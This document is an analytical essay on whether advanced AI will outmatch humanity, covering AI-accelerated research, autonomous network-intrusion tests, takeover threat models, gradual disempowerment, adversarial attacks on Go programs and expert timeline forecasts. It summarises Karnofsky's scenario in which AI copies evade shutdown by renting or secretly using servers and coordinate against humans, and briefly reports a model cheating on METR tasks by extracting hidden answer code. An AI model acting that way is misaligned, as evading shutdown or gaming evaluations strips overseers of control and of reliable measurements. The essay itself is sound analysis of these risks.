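Under this formula, doubling the pace of progress takes about three and a half times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power doubles too. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more computing power to match, and calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. AI would still indirectly cause the rest by giving the company a reason to buy more computing power.

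The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious doubt in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index also roughly doubled its pace, but it did so in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much and the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't jump until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, possibly for the same reason. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main cause now.

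Even if METR is right about the cause, a single speed-up doesn't establish Chalmers's second premise, which requires gains that keep leading to proportionate gains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that it will compound. He divides the loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first step but only slightly more confident about the third. He still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back progress at the second.

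### Breaking into a simulated network

Hacking, the fourth skill on Bostrom's list, has had a clearer test. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attempts by three OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and nobody deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

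Progress has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through an easier, weakly defended network, and the AI Security Institute recorded only three successes in its ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. That is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than one chance in twenty of doing the same. The attacks were also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

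The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, and its paper *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect performance with those safeguards on, as they are in the public versions. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching the network, whereas real companies can notice an intruder and respond. The test is strong evidence that AI is highly capable at one strategic skill, but it doesn't show that AI would beat human defenders, let alone that hacking alone would be enough to outmatch humanity.

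### Whether improvement would slow down

The most detailed case against self-amplifying growth comes from Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad, a philosopher, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts that they would then keep improving fast enough to leave humans far behind, for five reasons:

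- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If a computation takes ten hours and engineers can speed up only nine of them, it will never take less than one.
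- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits.
- Abilities have grown much more slowly than the computing power behind them. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best steady, linear gains.

Thorstad also finds Chalmers's evidence for the second premise very thin. Chalmers's main example is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This is one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better than everyone else, or that his computers could design anything. METR's estimate is better evidence, but it too covers only one short stretch of the curve.

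The objection about linear gains depends on the choice of unit, just as Chalmers's premise does. A 400-point lead in chess ratings corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, so when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad fairly asks defenders of explosive growth to say what kind of intelligence they mean, but those who call gains "merely linear" should do the same.

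Thorstad's point about ideas is stronger. He argues that discoveries get harder because of the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help. But progress can continue even as research gets harder. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad thinks such increases can't go on forever. AI could supply much more research labour before they end, but this would help only if the research is short of labour. Economists with the strictest view of bottlenecks would have expected extra labour to achieve little unless computing power also grew faster. Davidson argues that Anthropic's speed-up rules this view out, provided that METR has identified the cause correctly, but it doesn't rule out later bottlenecks.

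Thorstad argues mainly against the claim that machines will exceed humans by several orders of magnitude. He allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. To outmatch humans at Bostrom's six skills, a machine might need to be only moderately better at each. So one can accept most of Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion and still think that AI will cross a threshold that matters.

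### One missing ability

A machine's abilities can also have bottlenecks. A system that excelled at five of Bostrom's skills but planned very badly might start many projects and finish none. Schneider's "savant systems" have this kind of uneven profile. If success requires every ability in a set, the weakest one determines the result, so superhuman scores on the others could be misleading.

This objection holds for only some gaps. A missing ability blocks a machine only if nothing can substitute for it. A model without hands can pay people to move things, and a model that forgets can keep notes, although neither substitute works as well as the missing ability. Every way of reaching the goal must also require that ability. A machine that can't persuade people, for example, may not need to if it can earn money. And a machine that is good at designing machines might build one that has the ability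 it lacks, which is why Chalmers needs G to correlate only with the ability to create systems that have H.

Judgement may be harder to replace. Much of the evidence for METR's estimate comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is uncertain how well the findings apply to more complex work. Models also did badly when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations. If models can write and run experiments but can't tell which ones are worth running, people will still have to choose, and the time they take will limit how fast research can go. If those choices take up a tenth of a project's time, research could become at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. That is far short of an explosion, but it would still fit ten years' work into one.

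## Whether greater ability would put humans at a disadvantage

Machines that are better than people at something could put them at a disadvantage in three different senses:

- People lose a contest, because a machine beats them at something both are trying to do.
- They lose bargaining power or income, because others no longer need what they have to offer.
- They lose control of collective decisions, such as who governs, what the law allows and who commands the army.

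Any of these can happen without the others. Computers overtook the best chess players about twenty years ago, but the best players still earn a living because audiences and sponsors pay for games between people. A weaver whose trade collapses loses income but can still vote. Pensioners have little to offer employers, yet politicians in many countries work hard to please them.

### From ability to power

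People who warn about AI are usually most worried about losing control of collective decisions. Greater ability leads to that only if several other things are true:

1. AI is better than humans at the abilities that matter for control, such as the strategic skills on Bostrom's list.
2. AI can use those abilities at scale, with enough copies, money and access to machines.
3. Its aims, or the aims of the people who direct it, conflict with those of other people.
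4. Those other people can't compensate, for example by switching the AI off, outvoting its owners or using other AI against it.

If each of the four premises is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. A general with an obedient army of robots would satisfy the third premise, so it doesn't require machines to rebel.

An AI only has to be better than humans at one activity to beat them in a contest. People lose income to AI when it is both capable and used at scale. This doesn't require anyone to have hostile aims, since an employer who replaces staff with software may only want to save money.

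In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a lead, in technology and other things, big enough to let whoever has it take over the world. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If the number of AI workers a project can run doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as many as its rival. If the number doubles every year, the leader has only 1.4 times as many, and no single project is likely to dominate.

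A big lead doesn't guarantee conquest either. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom answers that human organizations hold back for reasons an AI might not share, such as fear of losing and difficulty getting their own members to cooperate. His answer is no more reliable than our guess about what the AI would be trying to do.

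Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 someone trains the first AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

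Karnofsky considers two ways humans might compensate. They could unplug the servers the AIs run on, but he thinks a large population of AIs could find human allies to rent other servers for them, or secretly use a company's servers. Humans could also rely on a balance of power among the many companies and governments that have AI, but he says this wouldn't help if the AIs all worked together against us.

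Karnofsky deliberately assumes that humans would be at a disadvantage and leaves the reasons for another essay. His numbers support the premise about the number of AI copies, but the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If half the copies stayed loyal, humans would have half of several hundred million minds on their side. But copies of one model may well share the same aims, which would make coordination easier for them than for millions of strangers.

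### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI ever plotted against them. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and workers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so people do most of the producing and buying.

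If AI takes over the work, workers lose their wages and have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to faster rivals that don't. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them. In this account, humans lose control because they have lost bargaining power.

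Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through investments or state payments, but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The argument doesn't depend on AI being hostile, so in one respect it is easier to believe than Karnofsky's scenario. But it assumes that people have influence mainly because others need them. Oil states give this assumption some support, since governments funded by oil need little from taxpayers and many of them are autocracies. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, perhaps because it already had strong institutions when it found oil. But Norway still needs its people's work, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy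 that didn't.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a chip shortage, or voters who dislike the early effects could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult because the pressure comes from several directions at once. For example, a government that protects human jobs may fall behind countries that don't. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

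### Slow adoption and strong institutions

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known case for expecting people to stay in control in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world without taking it over. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the word "intelligence" blurs the difference between capability and power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans gained this power by developing tools and institutions, and that AI is one more tool that can add to it.

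A capable AI system affects the world only after someone turns it into a useful product, people learn to use it, and organizations and laws adapt. Each of these steps can happen only so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic and social changes from AI to take decades. In the meantime, they expect people and organizations to stay in charge and to spend more of their work controlling AI.

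In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of slow adoption. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Almost a year after reasoning models were released, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them, and this changed only when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right aims, and that controlling it this way doesn't look especially hard.

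Their argument challenges the premises about scale and compensation, and is most convincing where an AI needs permission. A hospital can refuse to let software prescribe drugs, but a criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers doesn't need approval. Slow adoption also delays gradual disempowerment but doesn't necessarily prevent it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens similarly objects that a gradual impact doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

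In AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his co-authors dispute six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the two sides mostly talk past each other. For example, Alexander considers it crucial whether AI can improve itself, while they think self-improvement would leave the outside obstacles in place.

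They have since become more cautious about this. In September 2025 they said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and that researchers were nowhere near that point. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He said people should take this possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Four months later, METR tentatively attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. This makes Narayanan's exception more relevant than when he stated it, though it is not yet a discontinuity.

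### What comparative advantage guarantees

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks that only one basic disagreement remains, about whether AI can do everything that humans can do, but better. If it can, theahura says, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. Economists have known for two centuries why this doesn't follow. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work where its lead is greatest or its deficit smallest. This is the principle of comparative advantage.

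Suppose that an AI system and a person can both write computer programs and reports:

| Output in one hour | Programs | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI writes programs 20 times as fast as the person and reports 5 times as fast. If the person spends an hour writing two reports and trades them to the AI for two programs, the person saves an hour, because writing the programs would have taken two. The AI spends 6 minutes on the two programs instead of 12 on the two reports, so it saves 6 minutes, which is enough time to write two more programs.

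Both sides gain because AI time is scarce. Every minute the AI spends on reports is a minute it can't spend on programs, so its owner will pay someone else to write them. But nobody will pay a person more for a report than the AI would charge. The AI writes ten reports an hour and the person writes two, so an hour of the person's work can earn at most a fifth of what an hour of AI time costs:

| Cost of an hour of AI time | Most the person can earn in an hour |
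|---|---|
| $200 | $40 |
| $50 | $10 |
| $5 | $1 |
| $0.50 | $0.10 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in every row. But if the person needs $8 an hour to live, they can't survive on this work once AI time costs less than $40 an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade benefits both sides, but not that anyone can live on the proceeds.

So theahura is wrong that being worse at everything is enough to leave people without jobs, but cheap copies of AI might be enough. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power it runs on. The price of AI time will stay high if useful work for AI grows as fast as the supply of chips and electricity, and will fall if it doesn't. Cheap AI would make programs and reports cheaper, so a small wage would buy more of them, but it might not buy more food or housing, especially if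 AI-run businesses bid for the same land and energy.

Rising wages wouldn't show whether humans are heading toward a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Wages rise because cheap AI makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. They collapse when so few of those tasks are left that too many workers compete for them.

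All of this concerns income from work. People could live well without a wage if they owned shares in AI companies or if the state paid them a share of the profits. Whether they would also keep control of collective decisions is a separate question.

### Whether uneven abilities protect people

Current AI has a jagged profile, with some abilities far above the human level and others far below it. People might always be able to win by aiming at the weak spots, and the best evidence for this comes from the board game Go.

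Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo treated as safe, then surrounding and capturing the ring. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

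These results also show that players can't always be ranked by who beats whom. KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Even a partial order can't represent this cycle, because putting each winner above the loser would put every player above itself.

The weakness has been hard to repair. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In 2024 a follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

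A flaw like this could matter a great deal in Karnofsky's scenario, because hundreds of millions of copies would all share it. But Wang and colleagues' program practised against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its defeats. People in a real conflict might get few chances to practise unless they had kept a copy of the AI to experiment on. Hidden flaws also endanger people who depend on AI, since an intruder could exploit a weakness like KataGo's in a company's security software.

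Teams of humans and computers offer another kind of protection, but chess shows how it can fade. In a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Garry Kasparov describes a 1998 match in which he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Their skill at directing the computers and comparing the suggested moves helped them beat grandmasters who also had strong computers.

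Since then, chess programs have improved so much that a human partner now adds little. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over each move, nearly all games now end in draws. So human judgement remained an advantage for only some years after computers became stronger than people.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a huge amount of calculation is less decisive in most real tasks than in chess. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objects that humans didn't evolve to forecast elections, so there is no reason to think we are close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and that better AI will improve the human teams too.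 Chess supports the second point, since the amateurs of 2005 did improve by using computers, but it also shows that a team can improve until its human member no longer makes a difference.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is a good example of what happens when AI overtakes experts, because it happened there within months. By October 2026, language models could produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help, according to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026). In the few months up to mid-October, OpenAI published hundreds of results, some of which solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research" (Derek Thompson, *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, 2026).

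In November the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, including the original hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The proof took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). A month earlier, Terence Tao had guessed that humans and AI would solve the problem together in about 2050.

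Mathematicians are therefore losing the contest to prove theorems. The evidence on income comes mostly from a survey that three doctoral students at MIT published on 29 October. They collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, mainly in the United States. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Alberto Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, report the main results:

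| Subject of the question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | 70% | 9% |
| Effect of AI on getting a post that can lead to tenure | 76% | 7% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |

The respondents were volunteers, so unhappy mathematicians may have been more likely to answer. The first question, as Romero quotes it, doesn't mention AI, and other worries about academic jobs may have affected the answers. More importantly, the answers show that young mathematicians expect to lose bargaining power, but not that universities have cut jobs or pay.

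AI has already created some disadvantages for mathematicians. DeepTech reports that more than 60 per cent of the respondents who use AI in research pay for it themselves, and that about 17 per cent of all respondents spend $200 a month on it. Yet over half of the users say they don't like using it. Some now avoid talking about unfinished work, because a colleague could give the problem to an AI. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was working on and then presented an AI-generated proof. In cases like this, mathematicians lose to other people who use AI, much as Kasparov lost his advantage over Topalov once both had computers.

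WashU's *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* separates the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to what they do for society, such as insisting on proof. Universities could employ fewer mathematicians but need their judgement more. People still decide whom universities hire, and Etingof and Gerovitch want them to choose candidates for their understanding, shown in talks and discussions, and to stop treating published papers as decisive.

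The survey provides no evidence that people are losing control of collective decisions. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians can still decide which mathematics matters, and that asking only what will happen to the subject turns them into spectators. Mathematicians' control is not complete, because AI companies, which are also run by people, choose which problems to give their best models and when to publish the answers.

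The Riemann proof shows how control could become harder to exercise. It is about 17 million lines of computer code, which would take more than a year and a half to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Nobody understands it yet, but mathematicians can rely on it because the proof checker Lean has verified every step. A government that asked an AI to draft a budget or a defence plan of that complexity would have nothing like Lean to check whether the result served the public.

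## When experts expect the thresholds to be crossed

Experts disagree about when AI will be able to do everything people do. In forecasts made since 2023, the year by which this has an even chance of happening ranges from about 2028 to 2116. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from differences in which threshold surveys used and how they worded it.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

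AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025, but the opinions in it are three years old.

In the survey, 1,714 of these researchers were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 were asked about full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what is feasible, not what companies would adopt, and both excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The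 combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile. Jobs are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, not 69 years after it. Each researcher was randomly assigned one of the questions, so the gap can't be explained by one group being more sceptical than the other.

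Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only people who got the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Unlike them, the other group first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date.

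A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. The survey asked half the researchers for the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being reached, and asked the other half how likely it was to be reached by each of a list of years. It also asked researchers how far their own field had progressed towards human-level performance since they joined it, which gives another estimate of when the field will get there if progress continues at the same rate.

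| What the survey asked | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| All tasks, choosing years for given probabilities | 2040 |
| Progress so far in one's own field | 2042 |
| All tasks, both versions combined | 2047 |
| All tasks, choosing probabilities for given years | 2057 |
| All occupations | 2116 |

Even the combined date depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. If one researcher thinks HLMI is 90 per cent likely by 2047 and another thinks it is 10 per cent likely, the average is 50 per cent, although neither of them believes that. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

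### Earlier and later rounds

The gap between tasks and occupations appeared in the earlier rounds too:

| Round | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI researchers' predicted dates have moved later as well as earlier. The date for HLMI hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the next year. ChatGPT was launched between those last two rounds. The date for full automation first moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. For 15 of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, such as playing a particular game, researchers in the later rounds gave later dates than those in 2016.

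AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

These surveys are better protected against skewed samples than most. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* offered researchers $50 each to take part, and 15 per cent of those it reached did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI wouldn't be especially likely to reply. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than others and expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

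Who was invited matters more. People who publish at AI conferences know how AI works, but they aren't trained forecasters and may know little about how industries change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may also overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the dates as rough estimates.

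### A threshold that includes agreement

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked about AGI, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. Its definition requires a system on public sale that meets two conditions:

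- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

But the panel forecast whether more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, not when one would exist. The median expert put the chance of agreement at 80 per cent. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance of agreement at 80 per cent and, on the same assumption, gave a 50 per cent chance that it happens by 2047.

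The date of 2050 leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees. Someone who held all the median views would put the chance of agreement at 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The chance would reach 50 per cent only in the late 2050s.

Because the threshold includes agreement, a count of votes will eventually show whether the forecasts were right. But each answer combines a prediction about when AI will meet the conditions with one about when people will agree that it has. A panelist who expects AI to meet both conditions in 2040, and colleagues to take another five years to accept it, should answer 2045. This kind of question has confused even the panel's organizers. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its account of the panel's first results, after readers pointed out that it had presented predictions of what panelists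 would say as predictions about AI.

The panel is much more confident about AI's effects. In the same wave, experts gave AI on average a 70 per cent chance of mattering at least as much by 2040 as electricity did. So they think AI will probably have transformed society by then, but that most of them will probably not yet agree that AGI exists. They also think serious harm will probably come before that agreement. In the next wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will have killed at least 50 people or done $100 billion of damage. The following wave, covered in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits.

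### Forecasts that have already met the evidence

LEAP also asked how far METR's time horizon would rise. When the April survey opened, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the rise that experts had expected by the end of the year had come within three weeks.

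It is harder to say how far ahead of the forecast AI is now. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. For example, the model had extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. The best models have since finished tasks that take a person about a week, though not necessarily 80% of the time. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours in early October. The median expert on the panel expected it to do so in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

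Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, assumes slower growth than that. He had forecast about six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought this was on track. Six hours would still be well above the panel's 3.4.

People who follow these measurements for a living have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the horizon at 50 per cent success was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March it was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.

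*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts came somewhat closer. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had expected AI to solve 32 per cent of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July.

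The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI wouldn't solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked proof for one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. LEAP's experts had disagreed widely about the same milestone in 2025, when a quarter of them gave it at least an 81 per cent chance by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. Todd had put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

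If one event comes before its median forecast date, that doesn't refute the forecast, because a median allows a 50 per cent chance of the event coming sooner. A long run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence against the forecasts. But Todd chose which forecasts to score, and most of them concern tests and revenue. Forecasters did well on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large change in output or employment by now.

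Some forecasts have been too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

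Accuracy in forecasting test scores is also limited evidence of who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found the two groups about equally accurate about 2025. Someone can expect the same test scores as everyone else and still think HLMI is decades away, if they believe tests are a poor measure of the ability to do real work. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize.

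### The forecasts of late 2026

In November 2026, several forecasters brought their dates forward sharply. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, gave the most specific forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had changed its forecast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Two weeks later he published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which Erdil defended longer timelines.

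| Forecaster | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
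| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The first threshold in the table concerns a single profession. AI could cross it while still unable to wire a house, and perhaps while still worse at law than a good lawyer. When METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

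The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts considerably in a short time. When *AI 2027* came out, the project's forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. In August he still gave only even odds that AI would reach the first threshold in the table before 2029.

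METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up changed the group's mind more than anything else. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that at under 4 per cent.

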